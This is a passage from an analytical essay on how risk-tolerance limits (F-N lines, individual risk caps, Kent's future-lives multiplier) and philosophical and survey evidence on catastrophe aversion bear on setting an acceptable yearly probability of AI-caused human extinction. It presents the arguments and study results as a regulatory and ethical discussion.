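| Extinction event | 8,000 | about 8 million | about 24 million |

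The extinction event scores about 2,900 times as high as the scattered accidents. If the standard deviation were calculated as though deaths were independent, all three would score the same.

To find the permitted probability of extinction p, we can treat the hazard like a factory, so that β is 0.01 and the limit is 1. When p is very small, σ is 8 billion times the square root of p, and E is too small to matter. The condition becomes

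3 × 8,000,000,000 × √p ≤ 1

which gives p ≤ 1.7 × 10^-21 a year. Even if people chose the risk of extinction as freely as climbers choose theirs, with β at 100, the limit would be about 1 in 6 trillion.

The limit was designed for the Netherlands, which has about 17 million people, so a world of 8 billion might reasonably have one about 470 times higher. This would raise the permitted probability of extinction from a hazard like a factory to about 4 × 10^-16 a year, which is still more than two billion times stricter than a cap of one in a million. The formula would also reject the scattered accidents, since 8,270 is far above 470, so not all of its strictness comes from aversion to large accidents.

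It also shows where a slope of −2 could come from. Suppose a country has 1,000 independent plants, each with one possible accident that kills N people with probability p. The standard deviation for one plant is about N × √p, and for all of them together it is √1,000 times as much. Ignoring E again and solving for p gives

p ≤ (100 × β)² ÷ (9 × 1,000 × N²)

The permitted probability falls with the square of N because the standard deviation depends on the square root of p. If β is 0.03, this limit equals the Dutch line, 10^-3 ÷ N². The match does not prove that the line is right, because it depends on choosing 0.03 for β and 1,000 for the number of plants.

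Because the formula uses the standard deviation, making extinction a hundred times less likely reduces its score only tenfold, which understates the benefit of safety improvements. The score is the expected deaths plus three standard deviations. If extinction is certain, the standard deviation is zero and the score is 8 billion. If extinction has a 50% chance, the expected deaths and the standard deviation are both 4 billion, so the score is 16 billion. The formula therefore ranks certain extinction as better than an even chance of survival, which no sensible rule would do. This misranking doesn't occur at the tiny probabilities that regulators would consider, but it shows that variation is an unreliable measure of how bad a risk is.

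### Whether F-N lines give consistent decisions

In *What is wrong with FN-criterion lines for judging tolerability of risk?* (1997), Evans and Verlander objected that judging hazards by an F-N line can lead to inconsistent decisions. As O'Donnell describes it, the concern is that F-N curves are not a "disutility function". A disutility function gives each possible death toll a number for how bad it is. An analyst multiplies each number by the probability of that toll and adds the results, so every possible accident counts towards the total. With an F-N line, the analyst instead checks the curve separately at each number of deaths, and the hazard fails if its curve crosses the line anywhere.

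Two invented plants show the problem. The line is the British point extended with a slope of −1.

| Plant | Possible accidents and their yearly frequency | Expected deaths a year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 deaths: 1 in 4,000 | 0.0125 | Fails |
| B | 10 deaths: 9 in 10,000; 100 deaths: 9 in 100,000; 1,000 deaths: 1 in 100,000 | 0.028 | Passes |

Plant A fails because its risk of 1 in 4,000 exceeds the line's limit of 1 in 5,000 for 50 deaths. Plant B passes, since it reaches the line at 10, 100 and 1,000 deaths but never crosses it. Yet B has more than twice A's expected deaths, and its worst accident kills twenty times as many people. Giving large accidents extra weight would make B look even worse.

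The same thing can happen with the AI catastrophe that would usually kill 1% of humanity but has a 1% chance of killing everyone. The extended British line allows this catastrophe a yearly probability of 1 in 8 billion, so the yearly chance of extinction is 1 in 800 billion. The line also allows a 1 in 800 billion chance for a hazard that could only cause extinction. Both hazards are therefore equally acceptable under the line, although the first could also kill 80 million people and causes about twice as many expected deaths.

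Measures that add up weighted death tolls avoid this problem, but O'Donnell warns that those giving large accidents extra weight can be open to "salami slicing". Suppose planners score new housing near a chemical plant by the square of the number of people who could die. A development that puts 1,000 people in danger scores 1 million. If the builder instead submits ten separate plans for 100 people each, each plan scores 10,000 and the total is 100,000, although the same people would live in the same place. HSE's planning advice at the time had a related gap, because it considered the people who would move into a new development but not those who already lived nearby.

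Defenders of F-N lines have several replies. O'Donnell lists no significant disadvantages for F-N curves and refers to a 1998 paper by Hirst that considered the objection. He describes the lines as guidelines for a first assessment. An assessor who looked at both expected deaths and the curve would notice that plant B is worse than plant A. In the Netherlands, authorities can depart from the line if they explain why. A disutility function would need agreed weights for different kinds of harm, and HSE points out that many kinds have no generally agreed value. HSE accepts that F-N curves have drawbacks but has found them helpful "in the absence of much else".

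These replies work better for a chemical plant than for extinction. An inspector can compare a plant with many similar ones and use judgement where the line gives a strange result, but there are no past extinctions to compare a new risk with. For a hazard that would kill either everyone or no one, the line also reduces to a single number, the permitted probability of 8 billion deaths, and choosing that number amounts to choosing how bad extinction is.

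With a slope of −1, extinction is exactly as bad as 8 billion separate deaths. With a slope of −2, badness grows with the square of the number killed, so an accident that kills 100 people is 100 times as bad as 100 separate deaths, and extinction is 8 billion times as bad as 8 billion separate deaths. Officials might defend the judgement about the 100-death accident by pointing to public trust and the disruption a disaster causes. To extend the same rule to extinction, they would need a reason why the end of humanity would be so much worse than the deaths alone.

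## The view that extinction is worse than the deaths it contains

The best-known reason for this view is that extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later. Someone who counts those lives can defend a limit millions of times stricter than one based on deaths alone, though the figure depends on guesses about how long humanity would otherwise last. Others deny that preventing a life harms anyone, so they consider killing everyone only slightly worse than killing almost everyone.

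### Parfit's comparison

At the end of *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greatest difference between peace and the 99% war. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, even though in a world of 8 billion people the first would kill 7.92 billion and the second only 80 million more.

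Parfit's reason was that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If that whole possible history lasted one day, 5,000 years of civilisation would take up less than half a second. He thought two groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians would object to losing so much possible happiness. People who care more about science, the arts and progress towards a just world than about the sum of happiness would object because the greatest achievements probably lie in the future.

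None of the limits discussed so far accounts for this difference. A cap of one in a million on individual risk permits the total war with a yearly probability of one in a million and the 99% war with a probability of 1.01 in a million. Even the Dutch line for industrial accidents, with its steep slope of −2, would permit the 99% war only about 2% more often than the total war. The limits miss the difference because people who never come to exist face no yearly risk of death and aren't included in a death toll. Regulators could apply the cap in every future year to protect the people alive in that year, but it would still not count the people who never existed because of an earlier extinction.

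*Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?* (Roberts, 2025) discusses a case from the philosopher Jonathan Glover in which everyone alive can take a pill that gives them the best possible life but makes them infertile. If they all take it, humanity dies out, but the pill kills nobody. Each person's risk of being killed is zero, so a per-person risk limit would allow everyone to take the pill even though extinction would be certain.

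### Kent's count of future lives

Kent tried to include future people in his limit for collider experiments. He supposed that about 10 billion people would be alive at any time, that each would live 100 years, and that humanity could last for the Earth's remaining billion years. The number of future lives is then

10^10 × 10^9 ÷ 100 = 10^17

This is 10 million times the number of people alive at once. Kent therefore divided his limit by 10 million, lowering it from the 10^-15 a year he had based on radiation policy to 10^-22 a year.

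He called the calculation crude. It leaves out migration to other planets, which could make the future population much larger and help humanity outlast the Earth. The result depends on how many 100-year lifetimes fit into the time that remains. Longer lives would not change it, because Kent counts a 700-year life as seven lives of 100 years. The size of the population doesn't affect it, provided the population stays constant, because a larger population means more deaths now as well as more lives lost later.

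The next table varies that time, with a constant population of 8 billion, and counts each future life lost as equal to one present death. One column starts from the cap of one in a million, treated as a limit on expected deaths, and the last starts from Kent's figure.

| Time humanity would otherwise last | Future lives lost | Limit starting from 1 in 1 million a year | Limit starting from 10^-15 a year |
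|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 8 billion | 1 in 2 million | 5 × 10^-16 |
| 10,000 years | 800 billion | about 1 in 100 million | about 10^-17 |
| 1 million years | 80 trillion | about 1 in 10 billion | about 10^-19 |
| 1 billion years | 80 quadrillion | about 1 in 10 trillion | about 10^-22 |

Russell's range of 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion corresponds to a future of roughly 10,000 to 100,000 years, though he did not argue for it this way.

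Humanity might also die out for some other reason, and then preventing this catastrophe would save fewer future lives. A one-off doubt changes little. If there were a 99% chance that humanity would soon end anyway and a 1% chance that it would last a billion years, Kent's limit would rise only from 10^-22 to 10^-20. A danger that returns every century matters far more. If q is the chance of extinction in each century, the expected number of lifetimes, including the present one, is

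1 + (1 − q) + (1 − q)² + … = 1 ÷ q

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 80 experts whose median estimate was a 6% chance of extinction this century. If that risk recurred every century, the multiplier would be about 17, and the two limits would be 1 in 17 million and 6 × 10^-17. If the risk were 6% this century and then zero for the next billion years, the multiplier would be 9.4 million. The same estimate therefore gives multipliers more than half a million times apart, depending on the risk after 2100, and nobody has evidence that could settle what that risk will be.

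Kent valued future people as much as present people because he saw no reason to prefer an unknown contemporary to an unknown successor. He found some support in UK radiation policy, which required at least as much protection for people living at any future time as for people alive now. That policy supports him less than he suggests, because it protects people who will live near buried waste, whereas his calculation concerns people who would never exist. Kent saw part of this difficulty himself and asked who bears the loss of future lives. He thought that both the people who would never exist and those of us left without successors bear it, but he conceded that either answer raises problems.

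### If preventing a life harms nobody

On *person-affecting* views, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone. If everyone takes Glover's pill, no one who ever lives is made worse off, so no one has a complaint. The people who would otherwise have been born later lose nothing, because they never exist.

Roberts defends a more careful version against the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who considers extinction the worst of all practically possible outcomes. She agrees with him that people who might exist matter for their own sake, that a happy life benefits the person who has it, and even that someone who never exists suffers a kind of loss. But she holds that a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome. On this view, parents need not have a child, but if they do, they should make its life better rather than worse.

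McMahan replies that if a child's future misery is a reason not to create it, as almost everyone agrees, then a child's future happiness should be a reason to create it. By the same reasoning, he argues, the happiness of trillions of future people should be a very strong reason to avoid extinction. Roberts answers that the two cases differ in the way her principle describes, because the miserable child would exist and suffer, while a happy child who is never born would not exist to suffer anything.

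Both sides have uncomfortable implications to accept. Simple person-affecting views struggle with choices that affect who will be born. Suppose a society uses up its resources, and over the years this changes which couples meet and which children they have. People living centuries later are badly off, but they would never have existed under a more careful policy, so the choice was not worse for any of them. Parfit was sure that there must be a moral objection to such a policy, but admitted that he had not found the principle behind it.

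Adding up future lives leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than billions of people with excellent lives. Roberts also worries that if extinction is the worst outcome, avoiding it could justify making many existing people much worse off. For example, by Kent's numbers, with 80 quadrillion future lives at stake, lowering the chance of extinction by 1 in 10 million would be worth as much as saving all 8 billion people now alive.

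People who hold a person-affecting view still have strong reasons to prevent extinction. Eight billion people would lose the rest of their lives, and many might suffer pain or terror first. If they saw the end coming, they would also grieve for each other and, as Scheffler argued, for projects that nobody would continue. These reasons can support a cap on individual risk or on expected deaths, but they cannot justify Kent's factor of 10 million. In terms of deaths, the total war is only about 1% worse than the 99% war, and even that difference is open to question because the 99% war would leave 80 million people bereaved in a ruined world.

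Contractualists often leave possible people out of their moral reasoning. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, argue that contractualism itself does not require this. Contractualists therefore need a further argument to claim that the loss of future lives is no part of what makes extinction wrong.

One can also value humanity's survival without counting future lives. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die even if humanity does not go extinct, many of them horribly and before their time. In that case, though, other people will survive them. Frick (2020), in *On the survival of humanity*, explores the idea that humanity has value in itself and that trying to sustain it is the right response to that value. Similarly, a person can think a species or a great work of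 art worth preserving without believing that the world needs as many members of the species or copies of the work as possible.

This seems to me the most promising reason for treating extinction as special, since it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion.

This view does not produce a number, however. The value of humanity need not grow with the number of people who would have lived, so anyone using this view to justify a risk limit of 10^-22 would have to explain why humanity's survival matters as much as 80 quadrillion lives.

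### What people say when asked

Kent thought that policy on catastrophes should follow the majority's view on whether killing everyone is far worse than killing almost everyone. He also thought the public had not debated the question enough for anyone to know that view. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of Parfit's comparison to 1,251 people in Britain. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills 100%. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first two or the last two. The researchers chose 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible.

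They assigned participants at random to five versions of the question. One replaced people with zebras, and another replaced death with sterility. In a third, they asked participants to remember the long-term consequences, explaining that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its people and go on to a long future, but would have no future after extinction. In the last, they told participants that if humanity survived, it would have a future without war, crime or sadness. The researchers repeated the study with 855 Americans, and used two of the versions with 196 Oxford students and 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. The table gives the share who thought the difference between 80% and 100% was the greater one.

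| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about most people's first answer. Schubert and colleagues think participants focused on the victims and overlooked the future, which would explain why the share who judged extinction uniquely bad rose when the victims were zebras. The share also rose in Britain when the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them, but the American result for sterility was not statistically distinguishable from the result for the basic question.

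The reminder about the long term roughly doubled the share in both countries, though some participants may have inferred from it which answer the researchers expected. Half of the British participants and about 60% of the Americans still saw the greater difference between no catastrophe and 80% dead. They had just read that extinction would leave humanity without a future, so forgetting this cannot fully explain their answer. Some may hold a person-affecting view. In a separate survey, 183 Americans rated whether a new happy person makes the world better, and their average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to neutral.

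The question measures only which difference people think is greater. Someone who thinks extinction is twice as bad as losing 80% of humanity could give the same answer as someone who thinks it is ten million times as bad, so a regulator cannot use the results to work out how much stricter a limit should be.

Later surveys gave mixed results. When Coleman and colleagues gave Americans a list of reasons why extinction would be bad, the reasons respondents endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. But another group of 251 Americans ranked reducing the risk of extinction sixth among eight issues for society, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. People who give it low priority may still want a strict limit, since they may think the risk is small or hard to reduce,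 but these answers hardly show that a majority favours Kent's factor of 10 million.

### Extinction and collapse

Parfit's claim also depends on the survivors of the 99% war rebuilding, so that only the total war ends human history. If they never rebuild, both wars destroy most of what he wanted to protect.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes extinction, in which no member of *Homo sapiens* is left alive, from irreversible collapse, in which people may survive but humanity permanently loses the capacity to maintain or rebuild a viable civilisation. The death toll alone is not enough to tell a recoverable disaster from a permanent one, because two catastrophes that kill the same number of people may leave the survivors with very different amounts of knowledge and organisation.

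Suppose a war killed 99% of people and the population then stayed at 80 million. Over the next billion years, 800 trillion people would live, 1% as many as if the population had recovered. Someone who counts future lives should therefore find this collapse almost as bad as extinction. People who care most about science and the arts might agree if the survivors never regained them. On a person-affecting view, the collapse is bad because of the deaths and the survivors' hardship, and the people who are never born don't count.

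Even a modest chance of permanent collapse changes Kent's calculation. If the survivors of the 99% war had a 10% chance of never rebuilding, the war would destroy about a tenth of humanity's future in expectation. Its risk limit should then be about ten times more lenient than the limit for extinction, not millions of times.

A regulator who adopted a limit of 1 in 100 million a year would have to specify whether it covered collapse. If it covered only extinction, an AI system could meet it while carrying a 1 in 50,000 yearly chance of a disaster that killed 5% of humanity and left everyone else permanently unable to rebuild. A cap on individual risk of one in a million a year would also allow this, because the average person's yearly risk of being killed would be 5% of 1 in 50,000, which is one in a million.

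Including collapse makes a limit harder to apply. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* proposes no universal threshold for collapse. Assessors would have to decide which functions of civilisation matter, how much of them humanity must lose before civilisation has collapsed, and what would count as recovery. They would also need a time horizon, but they could not use it to prove that the loss was permanent, because societies that had not recovered after 500 years might still recover later.

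Extinction is easier to define, but it is harder to show that AI could cause it. People are widely scattered and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, so evidence that AI could wreck the world's institutions does not show that it could kill every survivor.

A yearly limit also has to specify when extinction occurs. A catastrophe might leave its survivors unable to have children, and the last of them might die 80 years later. The limit could count this as extinction in the year of the catastrophe or only in the year of the last death. If it used the year of the last death, the catastrophe would not count against the limit for 80 years, even though it had already made extinction unavoidable.

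## Whether one shared catastrophe is worse than the same number of scattered deaths

The loss of future generations is one reason to treat extinction as worse than 8 billion separate deaths. Another possible reason is that the victims would all die together. Economists study whether this matters in itself with examples in which only two people are at risk and the expected number of deaths is always the same.

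### Two people and a coin

*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) discusses an example from the economist Peter Diamond in which a coin toss decides who lives. The table gives three versions of the example, with the two people named Ada and Ben, and adds a fourth, Two Coins, in which a separate toss decides each person's fate.

| Lottery | What happens | Risk of death | Chance of 0, 1 and 2 deaths |
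|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Fate | Both live on heads and both die on tails | 1/2 each | 50%, 0%, 50% |
| Two Coins | Each person tosses a coin and dies on tails | 1/2 each | 25%, 50%, 25% |
| Random Victim | Ada dies on heads and Ben dies on tails | 1/2 each | 0%, 100%, 0% |
| Fixed Victim | Ben dies whichever way the coin lands | Ada 0, Ben 1 | 0%, 100%, 0% |

All four lotteries have one expected death, so someone who counts only expected deaths is indifferent between them. A cap of one half on individual risk would forbid Fixed Victim and permit the other three.

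Rheinberger and Treich define catastrophe aversion as a preference for the less spread-out of two distributions with the same average number of deaths. A catastrophe-averse person therefore prefers Random Victim to Two Coins, and Two Coins to Shared Fate. Someone who wants people to end up equally well off ranks the three in the opposite order, because Ada and Ben always meet the same fate in Shared Fate, half the time in Two Coins, and never in Random Victim.

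Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, distinguish this *ex post* equality from *ex ante* equality, which concerns people's chances beforehand. Ex ante equality counts against Fixed Victim but does not favor any of the other three lotteries over the others, because in each of them Ada and Ben are equally likely to die.

An extinction event is Shared Fate on a global scale, and scattered accidents are closest to Two Coins. Two examples show why someone might prefer either. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that if a family of four must fly, and one of the four available aircraft is defective but nobody knows which, they should share a plane so that none of them is left grieving for the others. The US president and vice president, by contrast, travel separately so that one of them will survive to govern.

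Both reasons apply to extinction, and they support opposite conclusions. But the need for someone to carry on concerns what the survivors would do, so it depends on the value of humanity's future and does not show that two deaths are worse because they happen together.

### Keeney's theorem

Keeney (1980) proved in *Equity and Public Risk* that a preference for equal risks conflicts with catastrophe aversion. His theorem concerns a regulator who gives each possible number of deaths a utility, which measures how good that outcome is, and chooses the option with the highest average utility. The utilities of no deaths, one death and two deaths are u(0), u(1) and u(2).

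Suppose the regulator starts with Fixed Victim, which has utility u(1), and can share the risk equally by switching to Two Coins. A regulator who prefers equal risks will switch, so

¼u(0) + ½u(1) + ¼u(2) > u(1)

Subtracting ½u(1) from both sides and doubling the result gives

½u(0) + ½u(2) > u(1)

The left side is the utility of Shared Fate, an even chance that both people die. A regulator who prefers two independent 50% risks to one certain death must therefore also prefer Shared Fate to the certain death, which is the opposite of catastrophe aversion.

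The same conflict arises with less extreme risks. If Ben has a 15% risk of death and Ada has an independent 5% risk, the chance that both die is 0.75%. If each has a 10% risk instead, the expected number of deaths is the same, but the chance that both die rises to 1% and the chance that neither dies rises from 80.75% to 81%. Making independent risks more equal, with the same expected number of deaths, always makes the number of deaths more variable.

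Keeney assumed that the alternatives were otherwise equal, for example in the benefits people receive, that only the number of deaths affects utility, and that the risks were independent. In *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2018) say that the independence assumption limits the theorem's relevance to real catastrophes, and they extend the analysis mathematically to dependent risks.

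If Ada's risk is p and Ben's is q, the chance that both die is

p × q + c

where c is the covariance between their deaths. It is zero for independent risks and positive when the two tend to die together. Making p and q more equal raises p × q, so the outcome becomes more catastrophic unless c falls enough to compensate. Moving from Fixed Victim to Random Victim does exactly this. The product p × q rises from 0 to ¼, c falls from 0 to −¼, and there is still always one death. Ada and Ben now have equal risks, and the situation is no more catastrophic than before.

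The conflict also disappears when we compare an extinction event with scattered accidents. If each hazard gives every one of 8 billion people a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death, everyone's risk is the same under both. A regulator who is averse to catastrophes can therefore prefer the scattered accidents without making the risks less equal.

Keeney's theorem still has an awkward implication for extinction, because the utility of a given number of deaths is the same whether the hazards are shared or independent. The proof works for any number of deaths, so a regulator who meets Keeney's condition must always prefer the more spread-out of two distributions with the same expected number of deaths. They would have to prefer a one-in-a-million chance of extinction to 8,000 scattered deaths, merely because they like independent risks to be equal.

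But someone who cares about equal risks can reject the assumption that only the number of deaths matters. They will prefer Random Victim to Fixed Victim, even though exactly one person dies in both. A utility function that depends only on the number of deaths can't represent that preference, so Keeney's theorem gives them no reason to favour a shared catastrophe.

### Fair chances and equal outcomes

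Diamond used his example against utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's expected wellbeing and so ranks Random Victim and Fixed Victim equally. He thought it better to give Ben a fair chance. The philosopher John Broome, another critic of utilitarianism on this point, has argued that people who are denied a fair chance suffer an unfairness, and that a description of the outcome should include it. Neither argument shows that Shared Fate is better or worse than Random Victim, because Ada and Ben have equal chances in both.

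The economist Marc Fleurbaey gives priority to equal outcomes. In *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey 2010), he proposes finding, for each possible outcome, the level of wellbeing that would be just as good as that outcome if everyone had it, and then averaging those levels over the outcomes.

For example, suppose life has a value of 1, death has a value of 0, and the rule uses square roots to give priority to the worse off. If one person lives and one dies, the average of √1 and √0 is 0.5. Squaring that gives 0.25, so the outcome is as good as one in which both people have a wellbeing of 0.25. Random Victim and Fixed Victim therefore score 0.25, while Two Coins scores 0.375 and Shared Fate 0.5. The rule ranks Shared Fate highest, but unlike Diamond, it treats choosing the victim by chance and always choosing Ben as equally good.

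With 8 billion people, the same formula makes 8,000 scattered deaths a year about twice as bad as a one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction. The scattered deaths lower the score by about 2 in a million, because one person in every million ends up much worse off than everyone else. The extinction event lowers it by only 1 in a million on average. The factor of two comes from the square root, and a formula that gave more priority to the worse off would produce a larger factor. The calculation counts only people alive now, not the loss of future generations.

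Fleurbaey's rule can also conflict with what everyone wants. Suppose Ada and Ben would each receive a small payment if they chose Random Victim. Each faces the same risk as in Shared Fate, so both would prefer Random Victim, but the rule would still rank Shared Fate higher. Fleurbaey replies to such objections that Ada and Ben choose without knowing who will lose, whereas the planner knows that one of them will.

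Other formulas give the opposite ranking. Bommier and Zuber (2008) proposed one with an adjustable number that sets how strongly it penalises shared deaths. As Rheinberger and Treich present it, setting that number to 0.5 gives Shared Fate a score of 0.75 and Random Victim a score of 1. Both formulas are mathematically consistent, so we cannot tell from consistency alone whether dying together is worse.

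Economists have also asked whether society should care how many others a person dies with. Consider two lotteries for three people. In the first, a coin toss decides whether Ada and Ben die together or Cara dies alone. In the second, the victims are equally likely to be any one of the three people or any pair of them. In both lotteries, each person has a 1 in 2 chance of dying, and one death is as likely as two. But Cara can only die alone in the first lottery, while in the second, someone else dies with her in two of the three cases where she dies. *Shared destinies and the measurement of social risk equity* (Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli, 2009) criticises an earlier approach that had to treat such lotteries as equally good.

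Fishburn (1984), in *Equity Axioms for Public Risks*, examined six principles of equality for two people and worked out which are compatible. People who disagree about Shared Fate may give priority to different principles. Surveys can measure which principles the public prefers, but not whether those principles are right.

### What people choose

Most experiments ask people to imagine that they are public officials choosing between safety measures. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich list, 13 point to catastrophe acceptance, a preference for the option with the more variable death toll. Three point to catastrophe aversion, and three are mixed.

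In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984) asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, even though reducing the large accidents would have cut expected deaths by 10%.

Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995), in *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*, surveyed 222 people about the London Underground. 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. 23% preferred to spend a fixed safety budget on reducing large accidents. Participants valued safety more highly on the Underground than on the roads, but the researchers attributed this to control, voluntariness and responsibility,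 not to fear of a large accident.

Rheinberger (2010), in *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*, estimated how much weight people give to the size of an accident. In one experiment, participants adjusted one of two gambles involving deaths until both seemed equally bad. Most of their answers implied that the badness of an accident grows more slowly than its death toll. In another, participants chose between road-safety policies that differed in how often accidents happened and how many people each one killed. Their choices fitted a formula in which an accident that kills N people is as bad as N^0.84 separate deaths, so an accident that kills 100 people counts as about 48 separate deaths.

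*Do administrators have the same priorities for risk reductions as the general public?* (Carlsson, Daruvala and Jaldell, 2012) compares the choices that members of the public and public administrators in Sweden made about preventing traffic accidents that would kill up to 200 people. The public preferred to prevent frequent accidents that each kill one person. Among the administrators, about 40% preferred to prevent large accidents, about 40% small ones, and the remaining 20% had no preference.

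Some experiments used independent risks, which makes it hard to separate a willingness to accept catastrophes from a preference for equal risks. Keller and Sarin told 53 participants about 100 islanders exposed to a deadly disease. Participants could divide a serum equally, giving everyone a 10% risk of death, or give it all to the 50 northerners, leaving them with a 5% risk and the 50 southerners with 15%. Expected deaths were 10 either way, and 52 of the 53 participants chose to divide the serum equally.

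That choice makes the number of deaths slightly more variable, so it counts as catastrophe accepting. But participants almost always chose the option they called fairer. As Keeney's theorem predicts, equal treatment and catastrophe acceptance led to the same choice. We can learn little about extinction from this result, because everyone faces the same risk of extinction.

A similar experiment by Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, gave the opposite result. They asked 118 people whether society should accept the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of 100 or expose each of the 100 to an independent 1 in 100 risk. One hundred participants chose the certain death. When Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 people chose the independent risks.

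The other two results that point to aversion come from unusual groups or hazards. Hubert and colleagues (1991) asked 22 senior French officials how likely an accident killing 100 or 1,000 people would have to be to be as bad as a 1 in 10 chance of one killing 10. Someone who counted only expected deaths would answer 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. The officials showed strong aversion to the larger accidents, but they were responsible for local safety and may have had other consequences in mind. Itaoka and colleagues (2006) found that people choosing between energy policies focused on how many people a nuclear accident would kill, not on its probability.

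The wording of a question can change which option most people choose. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. When they described the results as lives saved, 72% chose to save 200 people for certain over a one-third chance of saving everyone. When they described the same results as deaths, 78% chose the gamble. Druckman (2001) gave participants both descriptions at once, and 43% chose the certain option.

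Experiments with money avoid the problem that choices about deaths are hypothetical. Friedl and colleagues (2014) found that people were willing to pay more to insure against losses that struck them separately than against losses that everyone shared, which suggests that they minded a loss less when others suffered it too. Experiments in which one person chooses a gamble for two people have given mixed results. *Catastrophic Risk Perception and the Shared Burden Effect* (Manghi and Di Cagno, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment on how individuals differ in their perception of catastrophic risks, with an analysis that allows for people who overweight or underweight probabilities.

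### From a few hundred deaths to 8 billion

Most of these studies involve fewer than 1,000 people, and extrapolating their results to extinction gives very different answers depending on the formula. If Rheinberger's formula held at every scale, extinction would be only as bad as about 210 million separate deaths, and a regulator who accepted 8,000 scattered deaths a year could accept a 1 in 26,000 yearly chance of extinction. If badness instead grew with the square of the death toll, as the Dutch limit on industrial accidents implies, the same regulator could accept a yearly chance of only 1 in 8 quadrillion. Rheinberger's exponent of 0.84 comes from choices about one to six road deaths a year, so applying it to extinction means extrapolating by a factor of more than a billion.

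Whether these answers apply to AI catastrophes depends on why people gave them. Some of Rheinberger's participants said officials should be held responsible for repeated small accidents, but saw rare large ones as random. A fault that keeps recurring on a road suggests somebody failed to fix it. An AI catastrophe might happen only once, but a developer who knew about the risk and accepted it would still be responsible, so people might judge it differently from other rare, large accidents.

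Slovic and colleagues argue that no formula based only on the number of deaths can capture the harm an accident does to society, partly because accidents can signal future trouble. A small accident may, for example, reveal a dangerous flaw in a whole type of reactor. This is a reason to worry about small AI accidents that warn of larger ones. Extinction could not serve as a warning, because nobody would survive to act on it.

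People may also fail to grasp large numbers. In experiments by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues (1997), participants became less sensitive to the number of lives saved as the number at risk grew. Their answers may reflect this difficulty more than a considered belief that each further death matters less. If so, extending the pattern to extinction would make the error larger.

The dislike of singling out victims extends more easily to extinction. Outcomes are most equal when everybody or nobody dies, whether the group has two members or 8 billion, so this reason to prefer the shared hazard does not weaken with scale. Someone who values equality can still think that humanity's survival matters much more.

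The legal scholar Cass Sunstein discusses a case much closer to extinction in size. He compares a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million people die, a 50% chance that 400 die, and the certain death of 200, all of which have 200 expected deaths. Sunstein would give the first risk priority, because he thinks losing two-thirds of the US population would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200 people. He worries that many people would give it the lowest priority, and Rheinberger and Treich count his findings as evidence of catastrophe acceptance. But even this case leaves most of humanity alive, and a person who would accept this risk to 200 million people might still refuse the same chance of everyone dying.

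### Whether public preferences should bind regulators

Rheinberger notes that many government agencies give extra weight to large accidents to reflect society's aversion to them, although there had been no evidence that lay people wanted this. His results and most of the others are evidence against that justification, at least for accidents of ordinary size, but not against a limit based on the disruption a disaster causes.

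The case for following public preferences is that the public bears the risk. If most people would rather prevent 300 separate deaths than one accident that kills 300, officials need a good reason to spend public money on preventing the single accident instead. The Swedish administrators were more divided than the public, so leaving the decision to officials could change the policy.

However, a regulator cannot follow preferences that reverse when someone rewords the question. The participants also had little practice at choosing for a whole society, and the studies usually told them to ignore what safety measures would cost. People can also misjudge the size of a risk. They tend to overestimate some rare dangers, such as plane crashes, and overlook others they have never experienced. A regulator can respect what people value while correcting their mistakes about probability.

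It is also unclear which public should decide about extinction. Most participants in these experiments were American or European, but an AI catastrophe would kill people in every country. Even a regulator who wanted to follow a worldwide majority would have to ask people about extinction directly, because we can't infer how they value humanity's survival from their preferences about road or railway accidents. In surveys about extinction, answers changed greatly when the question mentioned humanity's future.

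## Whether background risks and benefits should change the limit

The limits so far treat each hazard on its own, but people already live with other dangers and might accept a new one if it brought them enough in return. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction is tiny compared with a person's ordinary chance of dying, but large compared with the natural risk of extinction from asteroids. Researchers who weigh the benefits of AI against the danger have put the acceptable one-time chance of extinction anywhere from 1 in 87,000 to 97%.

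### Two backgrounds

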